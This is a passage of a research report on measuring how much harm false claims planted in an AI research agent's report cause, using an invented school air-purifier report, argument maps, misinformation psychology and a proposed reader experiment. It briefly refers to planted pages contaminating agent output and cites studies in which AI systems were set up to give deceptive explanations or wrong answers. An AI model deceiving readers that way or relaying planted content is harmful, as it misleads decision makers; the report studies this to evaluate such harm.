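Those acceptance rates depend heavily on one person's judgement. One of the researchers, who could see which model had written each chain, rechecked those that had failed the test of support. For Qwen3-32B, this raised the share of chains that were supported by the study but didn't match an expert's chain from 50% to 81%. The experiment also compared different explanations of an error, not different maps of one text, so it doesn't measure mapping accuracy. But its results are a good reason not to treat every difference from a reference map as a mistake.

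### Texts as long as research reports

*CompareDR* comes closest to the scale that a severity score requires. It uses a model to draw a graph for each of 360 research reports in a single pass. The paper doesn't report how accurate the graphs are, and the model that compares the reports is instructed to treat the arrows as unverified.

They did test whether the graphs were useful, by checking how often their system agreed with a human reviewer on 80 pairs of reports. The system agreed on 69 pairs when it used graphs and on 67 when it used summaries instead. A model that only read both reports also agreed on 67. A difference of two pairs is too small to show that the graphs helped.

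Other work on long texts covers only part of the task:

- *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) extracts claims from 50 full research papers, but leaves the complete map to future work.
- In *Capturing Legal Reasoning Paths from Facts to Law in Court Judgments* (2025), legal experts checked a model's arrows in 92 sections of judgments, not in whole judgments.
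- *LLM-INSTRUCT at UZH Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system that drew 13,323 arrows between paragraphs in 44 documents. Its builders couldn't measure accuracy because the test data came without correct answers.
- *ReportLogic* (2026) trains a model to judge the logical quality of research reports, which is a different task from working out which claim supports which.

Some systems save effort on long texts by looking for arrows only between nearby sections. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) offers this option on the grounds that the last argument in a document is very unlikely to be related to the first. But the two may well be related in a research report. The purifier report, for example, could open with its recommendation and give the price in a table near the end. In the 44 documents above, 72% of the arrows joined paragraphs that were not next to each other, though nobody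 has checked how many of those arrows are right.

### Different maps from the same text

Pirozelli and colleagues noticed that their system's maps varied considerably between runs, but they did not measure the variation. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) measured it for a similar task by extracting a graph three times from the same piece of a model's written reasoning. Two extractions overlapped by 0.89 on average for one model's reasoning and by 0.79 for another's. If each graph has 25 claims, an overlap of 0.79 means that two graphs share about 22 claims and each has three that the other lacks.

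Two measures of the graphs' overall structure varied by only about 3% to 6%. This is weak evidence that a severity score would be reliable, because one arrow among dozens hardly affects the overall structure but may determine whether the false price counts at all.

The extraction method also affects the map. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) compares two ways of finding relations in the same debates. When the researchers asked a model only for its answer, 45.6% of possible relations were labelled support and 32.6% attack. When they also used the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, support fell to 34.7% and attack rose to 45.6%. Stronger models may be more consistent. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), large and accurate models were especially consistent when researchers repeated the same prompt three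 times.

### Checking a finished map

Evaluators could ask a second model to check the map. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested this on 112 short texts with maps drawn by people. They made 404 defective maps by introducing one defect at a time: a missing field, a duplicate label, an arrow to a claim that doesn't exist, or a circle of claims that support one another. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed each defective map three times.

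The model caught 96% to 100% of each kind of defect at least once. But it flagged 11 of the 112 correct maps, and gave inconsistent verdicts on 6.2% of them when they were checked again. An ordinary program catches all four kinds of defect every time, in about a millisecond, while the model takes nearly three seconds.

The program's checks miss the kind of defect that matters most for a severity score. Finding it requires a judgement about meaning. For example, a map in which the founding date supports the claim that purifiers reduce absence would pass the checks, because it has no missing field, duplicate label or circle.

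The model raised false alarms more often on maps that included exceptions (13.8%) than on maps without them (5.6%), and it sometimes treated a claim that blocks an argument as one that supports it. In the purifier report, this mistake would mean counting the hand-washing campaign at the trial schools as evidence for purifiers.

### What one wrong arrow does to a score

Suppose a model wrongly attaches the founding date (D) to the claim that purifiers reduce absence (I), perhaps because a long-established maker seems more trustworthy. The table shows how much strength the recommendation loses when an evaluator deletes the false claims. It uses the same strengths as before, with I and A linked, and gives D a strength of 0.8.

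| How the map treats D | D is false | The trial (P1) is invented | P1 and P2 are both invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an aside (correct) | 0 | 0.059 | 0.170 |
| As an independent reason for I | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| As linked with P1 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.158 |

If the map treats D as an independent reason, the false founding year gets a small score when it should get zero. The error distorts the scores of other claims more. Because D appears to support I even without the trial, the invented trial scores 0.012 instead of 0.059. If the seller invented both pieces of evidence, the measured damage falls from 0.170 to 0.034. Correcting the founding year would bring D's score back to zero, but the scores for the invented evidence would still be too low.

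If the map treats D as linked with P1, a wrong founding year looks as harmful as an invented trial. A missing arrow can distort the score even more. If the model draws no arrow from the price to affordability, reporting a $500 price as $300 scores zero instead of 0.230.

### Working with imperfect maps

Bąba and Chudziak propose checking maps in layers, starting with the method that is most reliable and takes the least effort. A program first checks the structure, and a solver then checks whether the main claim survives the attacks on it. A language model reviews only questions of meaning, and people settle what remains. They have not tested the whole arrangement, but starting with the program takes almost no effort.

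Evaluators should also give the model a fixed list of labels, such as "linked" and "convergent". When Bąba and Chudziak had a model add detail to 112 maps, it never broke the rules for fields with a fixed list, but in 24 maps it made up a value for a field that had no list.

An evaluator can draw several maps of each report to see how much the score depends on the map. Pirozelli and colleagues suggest generating several and choosing the most coherent. For a severity score, keeping them all is better, because a map that includes D may look more coherent than one that omits it. Suppose two of ten maps of the purifier report treat D as an independent reason for I, and the invented trial scores 0.012 on those two and 0.059 on the other eight. The evaluator can report a typical score of 0.059 and a range of 0.012 to 0.059. If one report scores higher than another on every pair of maps, the comparison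 holds even though the exact scores are uncertain.

Repeated runs reveal only random variation. If a model wrongly attaches D every time, all ten maps will contain the same error, so some of the maps should come from other models and prompts. The range should also cover steps that people could reasonably read in two ways, such as whether I and A are linked, because that choice can reverse the ranking of the trial and the price.

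Thirty claims allow 870 possible arrows, which is too many for people to check, but they can check the few claims nearest the conclusion, where a mistake affects the score of everything below. In the purifier report, a reviewer would confirm that I and A support C and decide whether the two are linked. The reviewer should then trace each contaminated claim upwards, including any that the map treats as an aside, since a missing arrow would hide a false price. This is manageable for a report with five contaminated claims. Two people should do it independently, and if they disagree, the range should include both their scores.

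Researchers could also measure mapping accuracy on long reports without annotating hundreds of claims. They could start with a known map, write a full-length report from it with plenty of asides, and measure how much of the map a model recovers. Such reports would be tidier than real ones, so the results would probably be too optimistic, but they would give a first estimate of how often a model attaches a claim like D or misses the arrow from the price.

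## How readers respond to false claims of different kinds

An argument map shows how a report's claims depend on one another, but readers may not follow the argument. If most readers do follow it, a severity score should weight each claim by its role. If framing sways them more, the slanted claim about child health (F) should get a high weight even though the case for buying purifiers doesn't depend on it. If they go straight to the recommendation (C), a false premise matters only when it changes what the report recommends.

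Psychologists began testing parts of this question long before research agents existed, mostly with short news stories. Newer experiments use AI-written summaries, explanations and answers.

### False information that explains an event

Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave 61 students a booklet of 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. One group read that a short circuit had occurred near a closet that held oil paint and gas cylinders. A second group read the same story, but a later message said the closet had been empty. A third group read from the start that the closet was empty. In their version, the manager of a shop across the street had reported the fire, and the shop sold oil paint and gas cylinders.

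The students then answered ten questions that required inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. A coder who didn't know which version each student had read counted the answers that relied on carelessly stored flammable materials.

| What the students read | Average number of such answers |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 3.88 |
| Paint and gas in the closet, later corrected | 3.40 |
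| Paint and gas in a shop across the street | 1.13 |

The correction made no significant difference, although 80% of the students who read it could recall it. Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for people's tendency to keep reasoning from false information after learning that it is false.

The location of the paint made a large difference, about 1.4 standard deviations if the groups were of equal size. Poor memory can't explain the difference, because 80% of the third group could say what the shop sold. They remembered the paint but didn't use it to explain the fire.

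Johnson and Seifert argue that readers link events into a causal chain and, when they need to explain something, look for an earlier event that could have caused it. Paint could have fed the fire if it was beside the short circuit, but not if it was across the street. A correction that removes the paint without offering another cause leaves a gap in the chain, and readers fill it with the information they already have. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes a rival account, in which people retrieve the false statement from memory but not its correction.

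The experiment supports weighting a claim by its role, with two reservations. First, the two groups read different claims, because moving the paint across the street changed a fact as well as a role. Second, the shop did sell paint in the story, so no group read a false aside and then a correction, and the experiment can't show whether false asides also keep influencing readers after they are corrected.

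This evidence gives less support to weighting causal claims more heavily as a type, as PRISM does. Students kept using a false statement about what a closet contained. PRISM would presumably label that statement factual and give it the lowest weight, yet it was influential because of what it explained.

A cause in a story is also different from a premise in an argument. In the purifier report, the claim that purifiers reduce absence (I) explains why absences fell in the neighbouring district (P2), but P2 is the evidence for I. Johnson and Seifert's result suggests that the board would keep believing I because it explains the fall. The result doesn't show how much the board would rely on P2.

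### What remains after a correction

In a second experiment, Johnson and Seifert tested whether a new explanation helps readers stop relying on the old one. One group of the 81 students read only about arson, and the rest read that the closet held paint and gas. Of the rest, some later read only a correction, and some read a correction followed by a report that gasoline-soaked rags had been found in suspicious circumstances.

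| What the students read | Inferences from paint and gas | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Plain correction | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Correction and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Evidence of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 |

When students had another possible cause, they drew far fewer inferences from the paint and gas. They still mentioned the paint and gas about as often, so the new explanation did not fully replace the old one.

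Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) got less clear results in a later replication, reported in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. They ran a version of the warehouse story from Johnson and Seifert's 1994 article online with 78 people. The version people read accounted for about 22% of the variation in how often they referred to the paint and gas, with a plausible range of 7% to 36%. This time a plain correction did reduce those references. Adding arson as an alternative explanation had no clear further benefit, but with only 21 and 25 people in the two groups, the experiment could easily have missed one. Every group read about the paint, so the experiment can't show how much influence remained after the correction.

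The broader literature falls between these two results. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, corrections typically reduce people's reliance on false information, but often not to the level of people who never read it. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an eye-movement study, found this remaining reliance with new stories and cites two reviews that describe the effect as robust. The effect was weaker when the correction explicitly reminded readers of the original claim.

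Evidence is more mixed when the false statement is one item in a list. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which people read 27 statements about a man called John. Most were neutral, such as that he sings in his car, but one was damaging, such as that he had an affair. Some people later read a retraction of the damaging statement. Once retracted, it did not consistently affect their impressions of John. This fits the idea that false information influences people for longer when it holds a story together, but the result could also reflect the difference between judging someone's character and explaining a fire.

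These results matter most if the district discovers an error after the board has read the report. Correcting the price gives the board a new figure to use. If the district learns that the trial (P1) never took place, it has nothing to replace it with, and the board may go on assuming that purifiers cut sick days by a fifth. The damage score measures the difference between the argument as written and the argument after correction, but real readers may not fully revise their beliefs when a claim is corrected.

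A false claim could influence a vote less than it influences these inferences. Across all three groups in Johnson and Seifert's first experiment, 64.5% of students mentioned the paint and gas at least once without questioning them, but only 13.1% blamed them when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. A board voting on a purchase is also answering a direct question, and may think harder about whether its reasons still hold.

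A general disclaimer is unlikely to solve the problem. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that a detailed warning about the continued influence of retracted information made people rely on it less, though they still relied on it somewhat. A reminder that facts are not always checked before publication reduced this reliance even less. The standard notice that AI can make mistakes is closer to that reminder than to the detailed warning.

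### Framing and willingness to buy

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa et al., 2025), an experiment from the University of California San Diego, reports that people are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Nobody actually bought anything, but those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 60%. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that the 84% figure is for positive summaries.

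Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Even if we count each person as a single observation, with 35 in each group, the margin of error is about 21 points.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers picked summaries that had drastically changed the tone of a review. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), found that summaries turned a negative review into a positive one in only 1.4% to 2.2% of 1,000 Amazon reviews, depending on the model. If each reversal raised willingness to buy by 32 points, the average effect across all summaries would be less than one point. Summaries more often turned a positive review into a neutral one, which would presumably discourage buyers.

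The reader experiment was also added late. The version of the paper that Alessa and colleagues submitted for peer review in July 2025 included no human participants. The area chair later referred to a pilot study of decision making in their response, and that pilot was probably this experiment or a first version of it.

It is also unclear whether framing caused the difference. A summary leaves things out, so it can change the reasons for buying as well as the tone. In one of the team's examples, a reviewer praises a tablet at length, lists its faults and returns it. The summary keeps the faults and the return but cuts most of the praise, which changes the tone from neutral to negative. A summary that drops a complaint removes a reason not to buy. The purchase result could therefore support weighting by framing or by role.

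*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) gives further evidence that slant matters. People who used a model with a partisan bias were more likely to adopt opinions and make decisions that matched the bias, even when it went against their own party. But a biased model can slant everything it writes, and neither experiment isolates the effect of a single framing sentence such as F. Neither can therefore justify giving F twice the weight of a fact.

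### Whether readers notice irrelevant reasons

If readers follow an argument, they should give little weight to a reason that doesn't support the conclusion. For example, learning that the maker was founded in 1998 (D) should not make a board more confident that purifiers reduce absence.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) partly tested this in an MIT study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*. They asked 1,192 people to rate 20 statements each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). About half of the people rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. After each rating, an AI system told them whether the statement was true or false, and they could change their answer. The AI was wrong about half the time. Some people saw only its verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. The main results concern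 the headlines. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes the later conference paper as a study of nearly 600 people who rated headlines.

The researchers also judged whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the verdict would have to be true. Among people who saw explanations for false headlines, belief was lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid (regression coefficient −0.35, p = 0.02). This suggests some readers noticed when an explanation did not support the verdict.

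The evidence is weak for three reasons:

- The result did not extend to true headlines. Readers who saw through a bad argument against a true headline should have believed the headline more, but the coefficient was again negative (−0.31, p = 0.13).
- Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines. The valid ones may have been more convincing for other reasons.
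- The analysis treated thousands of ratings as independent, although they concerned only 28 headlines. The p-values are therefore probably too low.

Expertise may not protect readers much. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a deceptive explanation. Self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of real knowledge, but board members who feel confident about a subject could be misled in the same way.

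### Taking the answer and skipping the reasons

The same study also supports the view that readers respond mainly to the conclusion. A wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the total effect in both cases.

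In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) propose the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. Most participants could consult a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. It always added a short justification.

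In the first experiment, people without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who could use it scored 71.0% on puzzles where it was right and 31.5% on puzzles where it was wrong. They consulted it about half the time, and they followed 79.8% of the wrong answers they saw. They were also more confident overall than people without it (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

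The 79.8% overstates how often the assistant misled people, because many would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better guide. Access to a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, but people looked at it in only 52.8% of cases. If it had no effect when they didn't look, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they did.

Payment and immediate feedback helped people reject wrong answers, but they still failed to reject more than half. In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. A school board has a strong reason to get a large purchase right, but it may not find out for a year whether the advice was good.

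Every wrong answer in these experiments came with a justification, and Shaw and Nave did not test answers with a worse justification or none at all. The experiments therefore do not show that people ignored the reasons, since some may have read them and found them convincing. The bare verdicts in the MIT study are better evidence that a conclusion can persuade people by itself.

People also don't seem more careful about one kind of wrong answer than another. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, had people classify images of fictitious tissue samples using a biased AI system. In two experiments, it made no significant difference whether the system raised false alarms or missed cases of disease. Warnings about errors gave some protection, but people using the AI still made more errors than people working alone.

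If readers take the conclusion and skip the reasons, a claim's role still matters, because the agent used the claims to reach its recommendation. A board that never reads the price still overspends, because the agent relied on a false $300 figure when it recommended 400 purifiers. An invented trial that leaves the recommendation unchanged would do no harm to this board, but the damage score gives it 0.059 because it makes the case for buying look stronger than it is. For readers who only take the answer, a better score would measure whether correcting the contaminated claims changes the recommendation, and how much worse the original recommendation is than the corrected one.

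This would make the agent's reasoning more important than the text. The argument in the report may not be the one that led the agent to its recommendation, and a claim that looks like an aside on the map may have influenced the agent. Evaluators would have to compare many clean and corrupted runs to find out which claims did.

### Who readers think wrote the text

Readers' attention to reasoning also depends on who they think the author is. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories on a scale of 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an argument that people should keep fearing snakes because the tradition has saved lives. Each person saw one of four author labels or none.

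The comments were the same under every label, and only the stated author differed.

| Stated author | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None given | 2.40 |

Comments without a fallacy averaged 3.84, with little difference between labels. Readers rated comments with a fallacy about 1.3 points lower when they thought an AI had written them, but only about 0.5 points lower when they thought a person had. Their confidence in their ratings was similarly high throughout.

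This is the clearest sign that readers can respond to the quality of an argument. But the participants had just read an introduction to logical fallacies and were asked to rate logic. A board member reading about purifiers has no such prompt, so the ratings probably overstate how much bad reasoning ordinarily puts readers off.

The University of Utah's *When AI and Humans Produce Partial Truths* (2026) describes a study by Isabelle Freiling, Sara Yeo and Haoning Xue, who attributed vaccine messages that mixed accurate and inaccurate information to a scientist, an AI system or a scientist using AI. People found errors more acceptable when they thought a human had been involved. The study is relevant because contaminated reports also mix true and false claims. But this result doesn't show whether people believed the errors, or whether the role of a false claim in the message affected their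 response.

An AI label can also make people less critical. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, which they could revise. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was labelled as AI-generated. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Perhaps people trust AI more to score work than to argue, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

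The same contaminated report could therefore do more or less harm depending on who signs it. If a district official signs the purifier report and mentions that AI helped, the board may be less alert to weak reasoning than if the report came directly from the agent. A fixed weight for each claim can't reflect this difference.

### Which experiments separate role from content

To show that a claim's role matters to readers, researchers need to change only the role and keep the claim and everything else the same. The experiments above come close to this in different ways.

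| Study | What differed between the texts | Was the content otherwise the same? | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Seifert | Whether paint and gas could explain the fire | Nearly: same products, different place | Weighting by role |
| Danry and colleagues | Whether the explanation supported the verdict | No: different headlines and explanations | Weighting by role, weakly |
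| Danry and colleagues | Whether the verdict had an explanation | Yes, apart from the explanation | Readers mostly take the conclusion |
| Alessa and colleagues | Original review or AI summary | No: length, detail and tone all changed | Weighting by framing or by role |
| Shaw and Nave | Whether the AI's answer was right | Same puzzle, different answer and justification | Readers often take the conclusion |
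| Nahar and colleagues | The stated author | Yes | Harm depends on the label |

Only Johnson and Seifert deliberately changed a claim's role while keeping its content nearly fixed, which none of the experiments with AI text did. They used a story about a fire, with no recommendation to act on. The case for weighting claims by role therefore relies mainly on one small experiment from 1993, although its effect was large. The case for giving causal claims a high weight whatever their role is weaker still, because that experiment changed what a claim explained, not whether it was worded as a causal claim.

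None of these studies used a long report. The warehouse story had 13 messages of two to four sentences, and the students knew they would have to recall it. The other texts were headlines, reviews, comments and puzzles, which people can read in full in a minute or two.

Length could change the results in either direction. Few board members will read every page of a long report, so more of them may go straight to the recommendation and miss both the false price and the slanted claim about child health. But a member worried about the budget may read only the table of costs, which would make the price more influential than in a short text. An experiment with full-length reports would need to record which parts people read as well as what they decide.

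## Testing a severity score against readers' decisions

A severity score helps a school board only if reports with higher scores are more likely to lead the board to a bad choice. This is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence justifies interpreting a score as a measure of what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists and educators developed the theory of validity for exams and personality tests, but it applies to any score. Much of the evidence needed to validate a severity score can only come from an experiment with readers.

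### What validity requires

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity is a property of what people infer from a score and do with it, not of the test itself. Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026), in *The argument-based approach to validity*, make the same point about health measures, which people can answer differently in different contexts. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, show why the use matters with the example of the PSA blood test, which is strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because many men without cancer have high results and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help, but it is still useful for monitoring men after treatment. PRISM could likewise be good enough for comparing two very different attacks and still be a poor guide to whether a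 board should trust one report.

Messick names two main threats to validity. A score can be too narrow, missing part of what it should measure, or too broad, varying for irrelevant reasons. PRISM has both problems, since it doesn't count real findings that planted pages crowd out of the report, and a change of wording alone can raise it. The damage score is too narrow in a different way, because it assigns zero to the ozone instruction (S).

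Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed writing down every inference that leads from a score to a decision, then testing the most doubtful ones. He warned that without such a plan, researchers tend to collect whatever evidence is convenient. For a severity score, the chain of inferences has four steps.

| Step | In the purifier report | Evidence that would support it |
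|---|---|---|
| The labels are right | The evaluator marks the price (L1) as contaminated and as a premise | Other people label it the same way |
| The weights match influence | The false price changes what readers think of the purchase more than a false founding year (D) does | Readers' beliefs after each version |
| Influence changes decisions | The board orders 400 purifiers instead of 250 | Readers' choices |
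| The result holds elsewhere | The same weights work for a report on pensions with other readers | New topics and new readers |

These steps are linked premises. If the weights are wrong, perfect labels don't rescue the score.

No published study appears to have tested PRISM, VITAL, CRIMSON, the translation weights or the damage score against readers' decisions. Most existing evidence concerns labels, which are the easiest part to test. People agree with most of PRISM's labels, but Pan and colleagues leave calibrating its weights against readers to future work. Wanner and colleagues write that VITAL is closer to how users see errors, because mistakes in vital information damage trust more, but they tested it on altered answers and not on users. The radiology score CRIMSON comes closest to a test against decisions, since its results follow radiologists' preferences between reports, but the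 radiologists were rating reports and not treating patients.

This gap is common in AI evaluation. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A benchmark can measure the right thing before anyone has shown that it does, so *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far in concluding that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading". Likewise, PRISM's weights could be right even though they are untested.

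Other recent work sets a higher standard than a written rationale. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that researchers need formal models connecting scores to the abilities behind them. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) calls for a set of testable predictions about how the thing measured relates to other things, known as a nomological network. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two older checks to 56 benchmarks: whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and whether it differs from measures of something else (discriminant validity). The second check would be hard for PRISM to pass, because its score always lies between half and double the contamination rate. Its designers would need to show that the weights add information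 beyond a plain count.

### An experiment with four versions of one report

This proposed experiment is based on the purifier report. Readers act as the school board. Their instructions give the $150,000 budget and the same values for purifiers and overspending as the earlier example of decision harm. They read a report of realistic length, then choose to buy 400 purifiers, 250 or none.

The real price is again $600 a year, so the best choice is 250. A reader who believes the false price of $300 will think 400 is best.

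To separate a claim's role from its content, the researchers put the same false sentence into two reports that differ in who pays. In one, the district pays from its budget, so the price is a premise. In the other, a state grant covers the full cost, so buying 400 is best whatever the price, and the price is an aside. The researchers randomly assign each reader to one of four versions.

| Who pays | Version with the true price ($600) | Version with the false price ($300) |
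|---|---|---|
| The district | Recommends 250, which is best | Recommends 400, but 250 is best |
| A state grant | Recommends 400, which is best | Recommends 400, which is best |

The false sentence has the same wording and position in both reports, and it is about equally believable. Each report has its own clean version, so differences such as one report being easier to follow cancel out. The effect of the claim's role is the increase in wrong choices when the district pays, minus the increase when the grant pays.

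The recommendation has to change with the price in the first row, because an agent that believed the false price would recommend 400. This makes the report realistic, but if the false price has an effect, readers may have followed the argument from the price or gone straight to the recommendation. Two more groups could read the district-pays versions with the recommendation and the calculated costs removed. If the false price then has much less effect, most readers were adopting the report's answer rather than reasoning from the price.

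Some comparisons need two different false claims, such as the invented trial and the wrong founding year. The researchers can give both sentences the same number of words and put each in the same paragraph of a different copy. Separate raters would first judge how believable each sentence is, and the researchers would drop pairs with clearly different ratings. The match will never be perfect, so the version with a single sentence tests role better. Another group could read the slanted claim about child health (F), which PRISM weights twice as heavily as the price.

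The main outcome is whether the reader makes the best choice. The researchers would also record:

- the value lost compared with the best choice, in dollars;
- how confident the reader is;
- what the reader now believes about the price and about whether purifiers work;
- which pages the reader opened, and for how long;
- whether the reader opened a link to the maker's price list.

The belief questions must come after the choice, since a question about the price could prompt a reader to redo the sum. The price-list link tests one reason for PRISM's weights, which is that a false fact does less harm because readers can check it. If hardly anyone opens the link, that reason is weak.

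Researchers should offer a bonus for good choices so that readers have a reason to care, then pay everyone the full bonus because some of them were deliberately misled. They should also keep readers who skim, although most studies exclude inattentive participants. Many board members skim too, so removing skimmers from the study would make the argument look more influential than it is.

Every session has to end with a debriefing. People often keep using false information after a simple correction, so the researcher should identify the false claim, give the true figure, and explain that the research team invented the claim for the study. Anyone who read the ozone instruction must also learn why following it would be dangerous. The researcher can then ask a question to check that the reader has understood. A short questionnaire a week later would show whether the debriefing worked. Because the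 district and manufacturer are invented, readers are left with fewer false beliefs after the study.

### How many readers

Suppose 10% of readers choose wrongly with the clean report and 25% do with the false price. The researchers want 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. They also want a 5% significance level, meaning that it would report a difference only one time in twenty if none existed. The usual formula, with p₁ and p₂ for the two proportions and p̄ for their average, is:

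readers per group = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p̄ = 0.175, the term in brackets is 1.053 + 0.442, or about 1.50. Squaring it and dividing by 0.15² gives 99.4, so each group needs 100 readers. A common correction for small samples raises this to 113.

That is enough to compare one corrupted report with its clean version. The four-version experiment subtracts one difference from another, which adds noise. If 25% choose wrongly in the group with the false premise and 10% do in each of the other three, the study needs about 160 readers per group, or 640 in all. Smaller effects require many more readers. Even the simple comparison needs nearly 700 per group to distinguish a 15% error rate from a 10% one.

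### Why the test needs many reports

A study of one report shows only how that report affects people. The price in the purifier report may be unusually easy to notice, or the sum unusually easy to do. Adding readers would make the result for that report more precise, but wouldn't show whether it also holds for a report on pensions.

The table shows how best to use 2,000 readers when half read clean reports and half read reports with a false premise. It is based on assumed error rates of around 10% and 25%, and an assumed standard deviation of 10 percentage points in the true effect between reports.

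| Reports | Readers per version | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.6 points |
| 50 | 20 | 2.2 points |

Comparing two scores is harder still, because each report provides only one observation of how well a score predicts. For example, Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, compared methods for predicting which of two news headlines more people would click. With 600 pairs, they could reliably detect a gap between two trained methods only if it was larger than about 4 to 5 percentage points.

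A reasonable first study of severity scores might use 100 reports on different topics, with 50 readers for each clean version and 50 for each corrupted version. At 20 minutes per reader and $15 an hour, the 10,000 readers would cost about $50,000. Writing 100 realistic reports, each with a known best choice, would probably be the harder part.

### Comparing a weighted score with equal counting

The central question is whether a weighted score predicts bad decisions better than the contamination rate does, on reports that played no part in setting the weights. The test could go as follows:

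1. Calculate every score for all 100 corrupted reports before any reader sees them.
2. Use 50 reports to set or adjust the weights, and to convert each score into a predicted increase in wrong choices.
3. Predict the increase for the other 50 reports, which cover new topics and have new readers.
4. Compare the predictions with what those readers chose.

The predictive gain is the share of equal counting's error that the weights remove:

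predictive gain = 1 − (average squared error of the weighted score ÷ average squared error of equal counting)

A gain of zero means the weights don't improve predictions, and a negative gain means they make predictions worse. If the average squared error is 160 squared percentage points for equal counting and 120 for the damage score, the gain is 25%. With 50 readers per version, uncertainty in the measured effects alone adds about 56 to any score's error, so the largest gain anyone could expect here is about 65%.

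The number of false claims should vary from one to five across the reports, so that the test is fair to equal counting. If every report had one false claim among 30, the contamination rate would be the same for all of them, and almost any sensible weights would predict readers' decisions better. The researchers should also test a very simple measure that records only whether correcting the false claims changes the recommendation. If it predicts readers' decisions as well as the damage score does, evaluators can do without starting strengths and Shapley values.

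Researchers should set the main comparison before they collect the data, because they could otherwise choose from many scores, outcomes and subgroups afterwards. Jung and An did this, and reported that their own method had missed its target. The method identified the more popular headline 87.4% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the strongest rival, a difference that could be due to chance.

A good result would not show that the score is valid for every use. Messick warns that a correlation with an outcome is not enough by itself, and Cook and Hatala add that evidence strictly applies only to the purpose, setting and group for which it was collected. Weights that predict what paid volunteers do with purchasing reports would need another test before a hospital relied on them.

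### Experts and language models in place of readers

The most obvious way to save money is to use expert ratings. A school finance officer could read the purifier report with the false claims marked and rate each one from 1 to 5. These ratings would be good evidence of which errors ought to matter, but weaker evidence of which ones affect readers' decisions, because the expert examines each marked claim closely while a board member reads it unmarked among many others. An officer who knows what purifiers cost may also underestimate how many people would believe the $300 figure. Asking experts to forecast what share of readers each false claim would mislead would be better, and their forecasts could be checked against results from about 20 reports already tested on readers. Several experts should rate each claim, since translators disagree considerably about the severity of errors.

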